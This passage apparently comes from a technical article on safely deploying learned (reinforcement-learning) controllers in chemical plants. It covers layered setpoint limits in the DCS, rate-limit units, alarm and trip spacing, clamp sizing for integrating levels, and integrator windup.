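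In a plant, unlike on a robot, the DCS already records which loops are in manual, so most of the flags are available. Where a flag is missing, as with a stuck valve, inferring it is slower than on a robot, because a temperature or purity may take an hour to show that a setpoint has had no effect. A yes-or-no flag also describes a half-working valve poorly. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* raises the same objection to many earlier fault-tolerant robot policies.

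Separate policies for each configuration avoid the compromise, but the number of configurations grows quickly. With 12 MVs, the same as the number of actions in the chiller controller, there are 4,096 combinations of on and off. Allowing at most two to be missing at once reduces this to 79, which is still a lot of policies to train and test. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a single policy with several specialised sub-networks. During training, the penalties on torque, power and abrupt actions count only the joints that still work. A plant version would need the same change to its move penalties, or the policy would be penalised for moves that never reached the plant.

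Engineers can also keep the original policy and train a second one to correct it. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) does this for a robot hand. The researchers trained the first policy on the healthy hand, then left it unchanged while they trained the second. They simulated a locked joint by freezing its position command for a limited time, which is closer to an operator holding a setpoint than to a jammed valve. This approach is attractive for a plant because the approved policy stays as it was. In the two-by-two example, however, the correction to $u_1$ would have to be −4.71, nearly as large as the action itself, so a correcting policy with enough authority to help needs as much testing as the policy it corrects.

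The last remedy is to go back to the base controller. If one ordinary loop uses $u_1$ to control $y_1$ and another uses $u_2$ to control $y_2$, putting the second loop in manual leaves $y_1$ at its target and lets $y_2$ rise to 0.9. This is worse than recomputing by least squares, but operators know this behaviour and nobody has to train anything. But reverting whenever any MV is missing makes every MV critical. For a first installation, reverting is probably the right default, with flag-trained operation added for the few MVs that operators take back most often.

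### What a partial trial tests

Suppose the engineers begin with $u_1$ alone and leave $u_2$ with the operator. For an MPC, this is a fair test of the communications, the handover between operator and controller, and the model of how $u_1$ affects both CVs, but a weak test of using both MVs together. If the true coefficients are 0.95 instead of 0.9, the recomputed move of 0.55 puts $y_2$ off its prediction by 0.03, which ordinary noise could hide. With both MVs on, the same error puts $y_2$ off by 0.26 and $y_1$ by 0.24.

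For a stored policy, the trial result depends on how the policy was trained. A policy trained with availability flags will use what it learned for "$u_2$ unavailable", so a good result is little evidence of how it will act when the flag changes. One trained without flags or frozen actuators will send 5.26 and look dangerous, although it may be exactly right with both MVs connected. The trial could therefore lead engineers to reject a good policy as easily as to accept a bad one.

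Engineers can reduce both risks by grouping MVs according to how strongly they interact. MVs that barely affect each other's CVs can be switched on one at a time, and the results of each trial then apply fairly well to the next. A strongly interacting pair like $u_1$ and $u_2$ should be switched on together, with small ranges for both.

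## Where the limits are enforced, from the policy's code to the valve

A small trial range protects a plant only if something between the policy and the valve enforces it. On the invented column, a request for a new temperature setpoint passes through six places that can hold a limit:

| Place | Limits available | Who usually changes them | Still works when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's output layer | Range | Developers | Odd measurements push the network to an extreme |
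| Checking code | Range, move limit, data checks | Developers, or operators through a screen | The policy returns a bad value |
| Interface to the DCS | List of writable variables, timeout | Control engineers | The controller's computer stops |
| DCS setpoint limits | Range and rate | Control engineers, sometimes operators | The software above sends a wrong setpoint |
| Basic loop's output limits | Range and rate of the valve signal | Control engineers | The setpoint or the loop's tuning is wrong |
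| Valve and its positioner | Travel and speed | Instrument technicians | The DCS sends a wrong signal |

### Six stops on the way down

Many policies end in a function that maps the network's raw output $z$ into a fixed interval. For the column, this could be $u=120+8\tanh(z)$, which never leaves the full range of 112 to 128 °C. This bound holds by construction, so it is stronger than a limit the policy learned from penalties in training. Bloor and colleagues note that RL can account for known operating limits, but that explicit guarantees still need significant research.

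A temporary limit such as the trial range is better set in the checking code than here, because a clamp there changes only demands outside the range and leaves 121 °C unchanged. Replacing the 8 with a 2 here would rescale every action. A demand of 123 °C would become 120.75 °C, and 121 °C would become 120.25 °C, so even changes well inside the trial range would shrink to a quarter of their intended size.

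The checking code applies the clamp formula and can block action when measurements are missing or stale. It must also handle "not a number" (NaN), the value that a failed calculation often produces. In Python, `max(118, x)` returns 118 when `x` is NaN, but `max(x, 118)` returns NaN, so two clamps that look equivalent can behave differently. The code should test for NaN before clamping.

The next stage is the interface between the learned controller and the DCS. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Japan, a learned controller ran a distillation column from a separate station beside the DCS. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller exchanged data with the DCS through OPC, a standard for connecting industrial systems. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*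 reports that, before the controller took over, the plant's technical team checked that it interfaced correctly with the safety and alarm systems.

The DCS can also detect a failed computer at the interface. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) describes loop blocks in which a supervisory computer writes its setpoint to a dedicated input, and a setting determines what the loop does if the writes stop. This does not catch a failure in which the policy freezes but another part of the program keeps resending the last setpoint. The DCS could detect that failure with a counter that increases only when the policy makes a new decision.

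Below the DCS's setpoint limits, the basic loop has limits on its own output. If the column's steam valve normally sits between 40 and 55% open, an output limit of 65% caps the heat even when a wrong setpoint gets through. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* documents a current PID block that, by default, skips the range and rate limits on its output in manual mode. An external program can supply the output in that mode, so a learned controller that writes valve positions this way bypasses both limits unless engineers change the defaults.

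The last electronic limit can be in the positioner, the device that drives the valve to its commanded position. The one in GE Energy's *FVP 110 Fieldbus Valve Positioner Manual* has its own range and rate limits, and the rate limits stay active when a computer supplies the setpoint. Automation World's *External-Reset Feedback* points out that output blocks have separate limits for each direction, so a steam valve could open slowly and close fast. After that, only mechanical stops and the speed of the actuator remain. (Trip systems are separate from this chain.)

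### Why the DCS needs its own copy

A clamp inside the learned controller's software catches a bad output from the policy, but not a fault in the surrounding software. Suppose the clamp passes a valid temperature of 120 °C, and a bug in the next few lines of code then writes 120 to the column's pressure setpoint. Only a limit on the pressure loop can stop that value, because it applies to every setpoint the loop receives.

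Deliberate tampering is a similar problem. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in six other countries, warns that attackers can manipulate AI models and their software to bypass guardrails. An attacker who can replace the policy on a computer can probably also edit a clamp that runs on the same computer.

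A second check helps less the more it shares with the first. Suppose each check misses one bad command in a thousand. If they fail independently, both miss one in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a mistyped limit in a configuration file that both use, both miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. The DCS copy should therefore run on different hardware and hold its own values, entered separately. Google's data-centre cooling controller also has a second, local check. A second check does not stop a bad decision that stays inside the limits.

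However, the copy may not be active. According to Beall's *Interesting and Useful Features of the DeltaV PID Controller*, the setpoint rate limits of control blocks in Emerson's DeltaV system apply only in automatic mode, where the operator enters the setpoint. They don't apply in cascade or remote-cascade mode, where another block or a computer supplies it, and the range limits apply in these two modes only if engineers select an option. Yokogawa describes the same option, and without it the limits normally restrict only setpoints that a person enters. An engineer could therefore set all four limits, see them work in a test from the operator's screen, and still have no protection against the learned controller.

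Not every maker does this. *SV variation rate & high/low limiter*, a page from a Mitsubishi manual, describes a rate limit that also acts in cascade mode. The reliable test is to connect the loop to a simulated process, send an out-of-range value and an oversized step from the learned controller's own computer, and see what the DCS accepts.

In *How do you ramp when in RCAS?*, a thread on Emerson's user forum, a DeltaV user asked about the missing rate limit and was told to ramp the setpoint at its source. That is sensible for a trusted sequence inside the DCS, but for a learned controller it would leave the only rate limit in the software that the DCS is supposed to check. A small rate-limiting block inside the DCS, between the incoming request and the loop, is safer. In both Rosemount's and Rockwell's blocks, a rate limit of zero removes the limit instead of stopping the setpoint from moving,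 and zero is Rockwell's default.

### Access rights and change records

The learned controller's account needs permission to write a few setpoints. If it can also write the DCS limits, they are no longer an independent second copy. A device parameter that appears to restrict access may have no effect. Rosemount, for example, lists a parameter for controlling which computers may access a block's operating and tuning values, but says the device does not use it. In that case, the restriction has to come from the OPC server or the DCS's user rights.

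CISA and four partner agencies went further in April 2026, telling operators to assume that attackers are already inside the network and to judge each access request by identity, context and risk, not by where it comes from (reported in CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators*, 2026). For the column, this means the DCS should not accept a setpoint just because it came from the right network address.

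In the 2025 guidance, CISA prefers designs in which data leaves the plant network, directly or through a broker, and the AI system has no persistent access back in. These two recommendations suit a system that only monitors, but they are awkward for a controller that closes the loop, because it has to return setpoints. One compromise is to leave each request in a buffer outside the plant network and have a program on the DCS side fetch it, check it and write it.

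The guidance also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review carefully. CISA does suggest safety thresholds that trigger human intervention. On the column, the controller could make routine moves within the trial range, and an operator would approve any change to the range itself. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each site to set its own numbers.

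Changes to limits need a record of who made them and why. Rosemount's blocks increment a revision counter and raise an alert whenever someone changes a stored setting. An engineer can note the counter at approval and compare it later, but it doesn't identify the person or the reason. Rockwell's block can require electronic signatures from both a performer and an approver for operator commands, but it requires no confirmation by default. For the controller's own actions, CISA recommends logging inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine.

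### A limit per call is not a limit per hour

The column's controller has a move limit of 0.5 °C per update. If engineers later run the controller every minute instead of every five, so that it reacts sooner, the same limit allows 30 °C an hour instead of 6, and the setpoint can cross the whole trial range in 8 minutes instead of 40. Because nobody has edited the limit, no change record shows that it is five times looser.

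Equinor's *MPC Integration for NeqSim Process Systems*, documentation for a process simulator's control package, defines its rate limit per sample. In one example, a heater may change by up to 100 kW per sample. That would be 100 kW a minute with the 60-second sample time used elsewhere on the page, but 6,000 kW a minute with the 1-second setting that the page gives for real-time use.

The remedy is to store a true rate and calculate the step from it. Johnson Controls' *Rate Limiter* (2022) describes a block that updates every 5 seconds and multiplies its limit by 5/60 to get the step. For the column, 6 °C an hour is 0.1 °C a minute, or 0.0083 °C per cycle. Software with an irregular cycle can use the measured time since its last move, but that time needs a cap, because after an hour's outage the formula would otherwise allow a single jump of 6 °C.

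Units can also change between layers. Rosemount's setpoint rate limit is per second, while Yokogawa describes a limit with nearly the same name as the change allowed per execution period of the block. A limit of 6 °C an hour is 0.00167 °C per second. An engineer who copies that number into a block that applies it every half second gets a limit of 12 °C an hour.

### Different limits in different layers

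When two layers hold different ranges, only the overlap is available. Suppose the software allows 118 to 122 °C and an operator narrows the DCS range to 119 to 121 °C. If the software keeps sending 122 °C, the loop will stay at 121 °C. When the layers have different rate limits, the gap between the software's setpoint and the loop's grows during a move. If the DCS allows only 3 °C an hour, then 20 minutes into a climb from 120 °C, the software has reached 122 °C but the loop is only at 121 °C.

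The ranges might not overlap at all. If a new product grade needs a hotter column and someone changes the DCS range to 123 to 126 °C, the DCS clamps every request from the software to 123 °C. Rosemount's and Rockwell's blocks report a configuration error when a low limit exceeds the matching high limit, but they compare only limits within the same block.

In a trial, it works well to set the software's limits slightly tighter than the DCS's. The DCS limit then almost never binds in normal operation, and when it does, something is probably wrong with the software and the operator should get an alarm. This fails once operators narrow the DCS range themselves, so the controller should also read the current DCS limits every cycle and use whichever are tighter. Equinor's package takes the limits as input with the measurements every cycle, and its example applies the new moves only if the calculation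 reports success.

Software may read a limit without using it. MathWorks' *Update Constraints at Run Time* explains that its MPC can accept new bounds while running, but ignores a new value for any bound that was infinite when engineers designed the controller. MathWorks suggests starting with a large finite bound instead.

Operators often need a wider range than the learned controller does. For ordinary cascades, where one loop sets another's setpoint, Beall suggests using the upper loop's output limits, which restrict the lower setpoint only while the upper loop is supplying it. Engineers can limit a learned controller in the same way by adding a separate limiting block in the DCS. The block restricts the controller to 118 to 122 °C, but an operator who takes over can still use 112 to 128 °C.

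### A range that excludes the present setpoint

Suppose the controller has its full range of 112–128 °C after a successful trial, and the setpoint is at 125 °C when an operator narrows the range to 118–122 °C. The clamp formula then has a lower end of 124.5 °C and an upper end of 122 °C, so no value is valid. This is the same conflict as when the controller is switched on at 117 °C.

The software will still return a value, which depends on the order in which the code applies the two ends of the range. If it applies the upper end first, it returns 124.5 °C for every demand. If it applies the lower end first, it returns 122 °C, a jump of 3 °C, which is six times the move limit. The clip function in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, applies the lower end first and gives no warning.

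One formula that always has a valid answer clips the demand to the range first and then limits the move:

$$u_{\text{applied}}=u_{\text{previous}}+\text{clip}\big(\text{clip}(u_{\text{demanded}},\,u_{\min},\,u_{\max})-u_{\text{previous}},\;-d,\;d\big)$$

It gives the same result as the original formula whenever the permitted interval exists. When there is no such interval, the setpoint moves back towards the range at the full permitted rate, here 124.5, 124.0 and so on, and reaches 122 °C after six updates, or 30 minutes. Rosemount's and Rockwell's blocks also apply their limits in this order.

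Walking the setpoint back gradually is the better default, because a sudden 3 °C change can upset a column that was running steadily. But if the operator narrowed the range because 125 °C was doing damage, the operator should take over the setpoint and move it directly. The screen should therefore warn the operator when a new range excludes the present value and show how long the return will take.

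The rule also has to match the limits that the layer below enforces. If a DCS enforces the range but not the rate in remote mode, the new range would probably move the setpoint straight to 122 °C, whatever the software was programmed to do.

### Sending the applied action back

The clamp formula needs the last applied setpoint, which the software must read back from the DCS because it can differ from the setpoint the software sent. Suppose the software has sent 122 °C, the DCS has held the loop at 121 °C, and the policy's output is now 119 °C. If the software counts down from 122, it sends 121.5, then 121.0, then 120.5, and the loop does not move until the third update. If it counts from the true 121, the loop moves to 120.5 °C at the first update. The missing read-back delays the move by ten minutes and also causes windup in controllers with internal memory.

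Control engineers solved this for ordinary loops long ago. *FF function blocks*, a page on control.com, explains that the block driving a valve sends a signal back to the loop above it to confirm that the valve has reached the commanded state. McMillan and Vegas, in *Use External Reset Feedback for Cascade Control and Slow Final Control Elements*, recall a 1980s DCS in which a controller could drift to its output limit while another controller was driving the valve. The next generation of the DCS fixed the problem by feeding the actual value back.

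A learned controller can use the same signals. Rosemount's block sends the supervisory computer the setpoint after ramping, filtering and limiting. Rockwell's block gives the setpoint before and after ramping, with separate flags for a setpoint at its high limit, at its low limit, or still moving. Yokogawa's blocks can return the measured value instead of the working setpoint. This option needs care because, if the column is at 120.3 °C on its way to a setpoint of 121 °C, the software would calculate its next move from 120.3 °C.

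The log should hold the demand, the value the software sent, the value the DCS applied, the limits in force, the loop's mode and the policy version, all timestamped by the same clock. Without the applied value, a model later fitted to the data will be wrong. Suppose the software raised its request from 120 to 122 °C, the DCS limited it to 121 °C, and an impurity fell by 0.4 percentage points. The true effect is 0.4 points per degree, but the logged requests give 0.2. A controller built on that figure would move twice as far as it should once engineers widened the range.

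Limits further down also need to signal when they are active. Rockwell Automation's *Rate alarm* describes an output device that slows a large step, turns on a flag while doing so, and can hold the flag on afterwards. If the steam valve's positioner slows a move without setting a flag, the DCS still reports the full setpoint as applied, and engineers may blame the policy for a slow column.

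## Alarm, integrity and trip limits as the outer boundary

A plant has limits on levels, pressures, metal temperatures and other measured conditions before anyone proposes a learned controller. These limits range from those close to the normal target, which trigger a mild response when crossed, to those that trigger an automatic shutdown.

### From the target to the trip

| Limit | Who sets it | What happens when the plant crosses it | How soon someone must act |
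|---|---|---|---|
| Normal target | Operations staff | The controller corrects the deviation | Nobody has to |
| Alarm limit | A team from operations, control, maintenance and safety | A signal calls the operator, who takes a planned action | Usually within minutes |
| Integrity operating window | Corrosion, inspection and process engineers | Engineers review the trend, or operators correct it | From immediately to weeks |
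| Safe operating limit | The employer, from design data and hazard studies | Operators bring the process to a safe state | Immediately |
| Trip | Hazard-study team and safety-system engineers | Equipment cuts off the flow, fuel or heat automatically | The system acts in seconds to minutes |

The order of these limits can vary. Engineers can attach an alarm to any of the other limits, and an integrity limit may be tighter than the first alarm.

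The ISA standard *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) and the IEC standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) both define an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. exida's *Alarm Management* explains this definition phrase by phrase. A threshold that only writes to a log or triggers a control action is not an alarm. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, the team that sets an alarm records the consequence of a deviation, the action it expects from the operator and the time available. An alarm therefore protects against a misbehaving controller only if an operator is present and can do something useful in time.

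Integrity operating windows guard against corrosion, cracking and other slow damage. *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), recommended practice RP 584 from the American Petroleum Institute (API), defines them as limits on process variables that can affect equipment if the plant stays outside them for a set time. Inspenet, a trade site, lists three levels. A critical limit requires the operator to take an immediate, predetermined action, a standard limit allows a stated time for correction, and an informational limit helps engineers track long-term trends. API excludes product quality and design pressures and temperatures from the windows, which typically cover only fixed equipment. A controller given only these windows would therefore have no limits for pumps or compressors. API recommends managing all operating limits in one common system.

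In the United States, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. OSHA lets employers set the values of these limits. Written procedures must also give operating limits and the steps for correcting a deviation. The rule applies above threshold quantities of listed chemicals and, with some exceptions, to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg) or more of flammable gas or liquid.

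Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* points out that many companies use the term "safe operating limits", while the rule has separate safe limits and operating limits. Before copying a list of "safe operating limits" into a controller, an engineer should find out whether its numbers mark where operation becomes dangerous or only where it stops being good.

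A limit also needs a defined action. In 2023 a heater tube burst at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) found that an open valve had diverted flow around the heater and that covers blocked the air to two of its four lit burners. The tube metal reached 1,710 °F (932 °C), against a design temperature of 1,120 °F (604 °C). The heater had no adequate limit or alarm for this, so staff kept troubleshooting, although they could have shut it down from the control room. The fire severely burned an operator sent to turn off burners by hand. The Board recommended defining in advance the conditions under which troubleshooting must stop. A learned controller needs a similar rule for when it must stop adjusting setpoints and hand over control.

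The heater had a low-flow trip, but flow was diverted downstream of the trip's flow meter. The meter kept showing normal flow, so the trip could not detect the diversion.

Trips usually belong to the safety instrumented system, which IEC 61511 governs. The standard also limits how much credit engineers can give to an alarm. The Process Safety Leadership Group explains this limit in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Engineers must assume that an ordinary alarm, including the operator's response, fails at least one time in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, they must design and assess the whole function under the standard, including the operator's reliability.

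### How engineers space the limits

The same report gives the example of a fuel tank with a floor area of 500 m² that fills at up to 1,200 m³/h, so the level can rise 0.04 m a minute. The tank's internal floating roof hits a spar at 19.5 m. The trip takes two minutes to stop the flow completely, in which time the level rises 0.08 m, so engineers set it at 19.42 m. The operator needs five minutes to respond to the alarm, in which time the level rises 0.2 m, so they set the alarm at 19.22 m. Allowing another five minutes to end a normal transfer puts the normal fill level at 19.02 m.

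These gaps are minimums, and surges or thermal expansion may require larger ones. They also depend on the maximum filling rate. If engineers let a new controller fill the tank at 1,500 m³/h, the level would rise 0.05 m a minute. The operator would have four minutes instead of five, and in the two minutes allowed for the trip the level would rise 0.10 m, 0.02 m more than the gap. Widening a flow clamp can therefore invalidate an alarm or trip setting even if the setting itself hasn't changed.

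### A clamped flow and a rising level

Now take a much smaller tank, with an area of 10 m². A learned controller sets the inflow, and a clamp keeps it within 2 m³/h of the outflow at the start of the trial. The level $h$ changes according to

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}$$

where $A$ is the area. If the controller stays at the top of its range, the level rises by 2/10 = 0.2 m an hour and crosses a limit 1 m away in five hours. No output breaks the clamp at any point. A clamp of 1 m³/h would double the time to ten hours, and any clamp wider than zero only postpones the crossing.

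A move limit of 0.5 m³/h every five minutes on the inflow hardly helps. The inflow still reaches the top of its range in four updates, and the level crosses its limit only 7.5 minutes later than it would without the move limit.

The clamp can also cause the problem. Suppose the outflow is 20 m³/h at first, so the clamp allows an inflow of 18 to 22 m³/h. If a unit downstream slows and the outflow drops to 15 m³/h, the controller can cut the inflow only to 18 m³/h. Even with that full cut, the level rises 0.3 m an hour.

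A level is an integrating variable, so it keeps moving as long as inflow and outflow differ. Many temperatures and pressures are self-regulating and settle at a new value after each change. Suppose that on the invented column, the pressure drop (a sign of flooding) settles 1 kPa higher for each degree added to the temperature setpoint. The trial range of 118 to 122 °C then lets the controller raise the pressure drop by at most 2 kPa from its value at 120 °C. The controller alone can't trigger an alarm set 5 kPa above that value, but it could if a feed change added another 4 kPa.

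For a self-regulating variable, the range clamp limits how far the controller itself can move the variable, and the move limit gives people time to react. For an integrating variable, the range clamp only gives people time to react, and neither limit bounds how far the controller can eventually move the variable.

### Setting the clamp from distance and time

Let $c$ be the largest imbalance that the controller may add and $q_d$ the largest imbalance that other causes may add in the same direction. Over a time $T$, the level can rise by $(c+q_d)T/A$. To keep this within an available distance $D$, the clamp has to satisfy

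$$c\le \frac{A\,D}{T}-q_d$$

Suppose the small tank's trip is 0.3 m above its alarm, and $q_d$ is 3 m³/h. $T$ has to cover the time from when the alarm sounds until the level stops rising. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, and advises allowing for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen that alarm. If $T$ is half an hour, the clamp can be at most 10 × 0.3/0.5 − 3 = 3 m³/h.

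The distance from the present level to the alarm also limits the clamp. Suppose that distance is 1 m, and someone who reviews the trial every two hours should see a drift before the alarm sounds. The clamp can then be at most 10 × 1/2 − 3 = 2 m³/h. With a review every four hours, the result is −0.5 m³/h. No clamp is tight enough in that case, because the disturbance alone would bring the level to the alarm in 3 hours 20 minutes.

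The controller also needs at least 3 m³/h of authority to cancel the disturbance, so a clamp of 2 m³/h is too tight. A clamp of 3 m³/h is too loose with reviews every two hours, but reviewing every 90 minutes raises the upper bound to 3.7 m³/h, and 3 m³/h then meets every requirement. Alternatively, the existing level loop can keep controlling the level while the learned controller is used for something else.

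For a process with a delay, $T$ must include the time the variable keeps moving after the operator acts. A controller that saves money by running closer to the alarm reduces the distance on which the engineers based its clamp, so they should calculate $D$ from the highest level at which they will let it run.

### What trips leave uncovered

Slow damage can destroy equipment that never reaches a trip limit. In 2010 a heat exchanger burst at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the fire killed seven workers. CSB's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) traced the rupture to high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hydrogen gets into hot steel and causes internal cracks. Industry treated conditions below a curve of temperature against hydrogen pressure as safe. CSB estimated that the steel had operated just below the curve where it burst, and 70 to 120 °F (39 to 67 °C)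 below it in other damaged areas. An integrity limit can be wrong, so a controller that stays within it can still damage the equipment.

Emergency shutdown often comes after this kind of damage has caused a leak. When a pipe failed at Chevron's El Segundo refinery in October 2025, operators began the shutdown within 45 seconds, but the fire burned until the next morning. Chevron found that corrosion had thinned the pipe at a spot where nobody measured its thickness.

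A learned controller could speed up similar damage by finding a hotter setting that saves money and keeping the plant there, although none was running these units. Suppose a pipe loses 0.1 mm of wall a year at its usual temperature and 0.3 mm a year at a hotter one that sets off no alarm. If it has 1.5 mm to spare, the hotter setting cuts its life from 15 years to 5. A three-month trial at that setting removes only an extra 0.05 mm, which a routine inspection could easily miss.

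Time limits can fail in a similar way. Suppose an integrity window allows up to an hour above some temperature, and the controller repeatedly spends 50 minutes above it and 10 minutes below. No single excursion breaks the rule, yet the equipment spends 83% of its time above that temperature. A running total of hours above the limit would catch this pattern, which a timer that resets after each excursion misses.

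Variables that are each acceptable alone can also be harmful in combination. In a later safety alert, CSB advised refineries to replace carbon steel equipment that runs above both 400 °F (204 °C) and 50 psia of hydrogen partial pressure, the hydrogen's share of the total pressure. In a gas that is 15% hydrogen, raising the total pressure from 300 to 400 psia raises the hydrogen partial pressure from 45 to 60 psia. A vessel at 420 °F would then meet both conditions without any change in temperature or gas composition. Separate clamps on temperature and total pressure can prevent this only by also forbidding some harmless combinations. A joint limit would allow those combinations, but it requires calculating the partial pressure continuously.

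Running close to the limits places more demands on the trip. Suppose the level reaches the alarm once a year, the operator's response fails one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a controller runs closer to the alarm and reaches it ten times a year, the estimate becomes once in 100 years. If the controller also moves too fast for operators to respond, the estimate becomes once in 10 years. These estimates assume independent failures. If the controller and the alarm share a level sensor that sticks at a low reading, the controller may keep filling the tank while the alarm stays silent, so the trip needs its own sensor.

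Each extra trip also requires a restart, which carries its own risks. The Martinez heater was part of a unit starting up on renewable diesel for the first time, and the Anacortes workers were bringing a neighbouring bank of exchangers back into service.

### Inputs, penalties or hard constraints

Engineers can give these limits to a learned controller as inputs, as penalties in training, or as hard constraints on its actions.

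One reason to give the policy alarm limits as inputs is that the limits change. A level of 3 m leaves a comfortable margin when the alarm is at 4 m, but is urgent when someone has lowered the alarm to 3.2 m. The policy can respond differently to the two cases only if it receives the distance to the alarm and, as with availability flags, has trained with different values of it. Even then, the input doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit.

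Penalties suit limits that the plant may cross briefly or at a cost. They allow a graded response and can account for time spent outside an integrity window. But a policy will accept the penalty whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose running hotter saves \$100 an hour and raises the chance of an alarm in any hour from 1% to 5%. A penalty of \$1,000 per alarm adds an expected cost of only \$40 an hour, so the policy learns to run hot. The penalty must exceed \$2,500 to prevent this, and engineers can calculate that figure only if they know the probabilities.

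Discounting makes the problem worse for slow damage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute update, a penalty one week away has less than two billionths of its original weight. A penalty for a pipe that fails in five years would have no effect on training. Engineers have to penalize the damage as it builds up, for example with an hourly penalty proportional to the estimated corrosion rate.

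Hard constraints suit limits that must never be crossed. For a limit on the plant's state, the constraint needs a model that predicts which actions lead to a crossing. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues worked this way, and so does a safety filter. On the small tank, the clamp formula can serve as the model if the software recalculates it from the current distance to the alarm, $D$. With $T$ at two hours, the most the controller may add to a balanced inflow is $5D-3$ m³/h, which is 2 m³/h when the alarm is 1 m away and zero at 0.6 m. At 0.2 m the controller has to cut the inflow by 2 m³/h, the most its original clamp allows. Below 0.2 m no permitted action satisfies the constraint, so the controller should hand over to the operator, who still has about two hours before the alarm in the worst case.

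For a first installation, hard constraints are probably best for alarm and safe limits, with a margin so that ordinary noise does not set off alarms. Integrity windows are suited to penalties combined with a running total that engineers review. Any limit that staff may change should also be an input to the controller. The controller should have no way to alter or bypass the trip.

Training still has to account for trips. Many simulations end the episode when the plant trips, so penalties stop accumulating. If normal running adds a penalty of 1 per update, a trip adds 50, and 100 updates remain, a policy trained without discounting can cut its total penalty from 100 to 50 by tripping the plant immediately.

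## What happens when a learned controller runs into its limits

When a limit binds, a larger demand has no further effect. If the invented column's setpoint is at 122 °C, the top of its trial range, a higher demand leaves it there, and the feedback loop is open in that direction. The loop is still closed in the other direction, because a demand of 121.8 °C would lower the setpoint at the next update. A move limit can open the loop in either direction, because it cuts large increases and decreases to the same size of step.

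*Integrator Anti-windup*, a lecture for a University of Illinois control course, describes two effects of actuator limits. The response is slower, which no software can change. The plant may also overshoot and oscillate if the controller does not account for the limit, but better software can prevent this.

### Windup and back-calculation

The classical case is a PI controller, a PID controller without the derivative term. Its demand is

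$$u_{\text{demanded}}=K_p\,e+I,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=K_i\,e$$

where $e$ is the error, $K_p$ the proportional gain and $K_i$ the integral gain. The integral $I$ keeps changing until the error is zero, which is how the controller removes a persistent error. At a limit the error may never reach zero, so $I$ keeps growing.

Suppose a PI controller adjusts the column's setpoint to hold a second temperature, near the top of the column, at its target. The integral gain is 0.1 per minute, and for now there is no proportional action. The demand has just reached the clamp at 122 °C when a cold feed keeps the second temperature 1 °C below its target for 60 minutes. The demand rises by 0.1 × 1 × 60 = 6 °C, to 128 °C, while the applied setpoint stays at 122 °C.

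The feed then warms up, and the second temperature is 1 °C too high. The controller should lower the setpoint immediately, but its demand falls from 128 °C at only 0.1 °C a minute and takes another 60 minutes to reach 122 °C. During that hour the column is too hot, and the setpoint stays at the clamp's upper limit. Proportional action shortens the delay. With a gain of 1, the demand drops 2 °C as soon as the error reverses, and the remaining 4 °C takes 40 minutes.

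Back-calculation, a remedy from the 1960s, feeds the gap between the demanded and the applied action back into the integral:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=K_i\,e+\frac{u_{\text{applied}}-u_{\text{demanded}}}{T_t}$$

The time $T_t$ sets how strongly the gap acts. Calerga's teaching module *PID Windup* points out that the added term is zero when no limit binds, so it leaves normal control unchanged. At the clamp, the excess demand stops growing at $K_i\,e\,T_t$, where the two terms cancel. With $T_t$ at 5 minutes, this is 0.1 × 1 × 5 = 0.5 °C instead of 6 °C. When the error reverses, the demand returns to 122 °C in about three and a half minutes instead of an hour.

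A simpler remedy is to stop the integral from accumulating while a limit binds. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021) use this rule in a PID controller tuned by reinforcement learning (*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*). The rule should block only errors that would push the demand further past the limit. If it also blocked errors in the other direction, the integral-only controller on the column would never leave the clamp.

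### Where a learned policy holds the same memory

A network that receives only the current measurements has no internal state, so it cannot wind up in this sense. When the error reverses, the network's output changes at the next update, however long the limit has been binding. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid note in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) that most RL algorithms favour such networks, and that the resulting policies often leave a persistent error because the network only approximates the best policy and training stops after a finite time. Engineers add memory to remove that error, but the added memory makes windup possible.

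| Where the memory is | What builds up while a limit binds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated error among the policy's inputs | The sum of past errors | Back-calculation, or pausing the sum |
| Internal state of a recurrent network | Traces of a long, one-sided error | Training with limits that bind, and the applied action as an input |
| Outputs defined as changes to the policy's own last demand | The demand itself | Adding each change to the last applied action |
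| An estimator that receives the demanded action | A false estimate of the plant's state | Giving the estimator the applied action |

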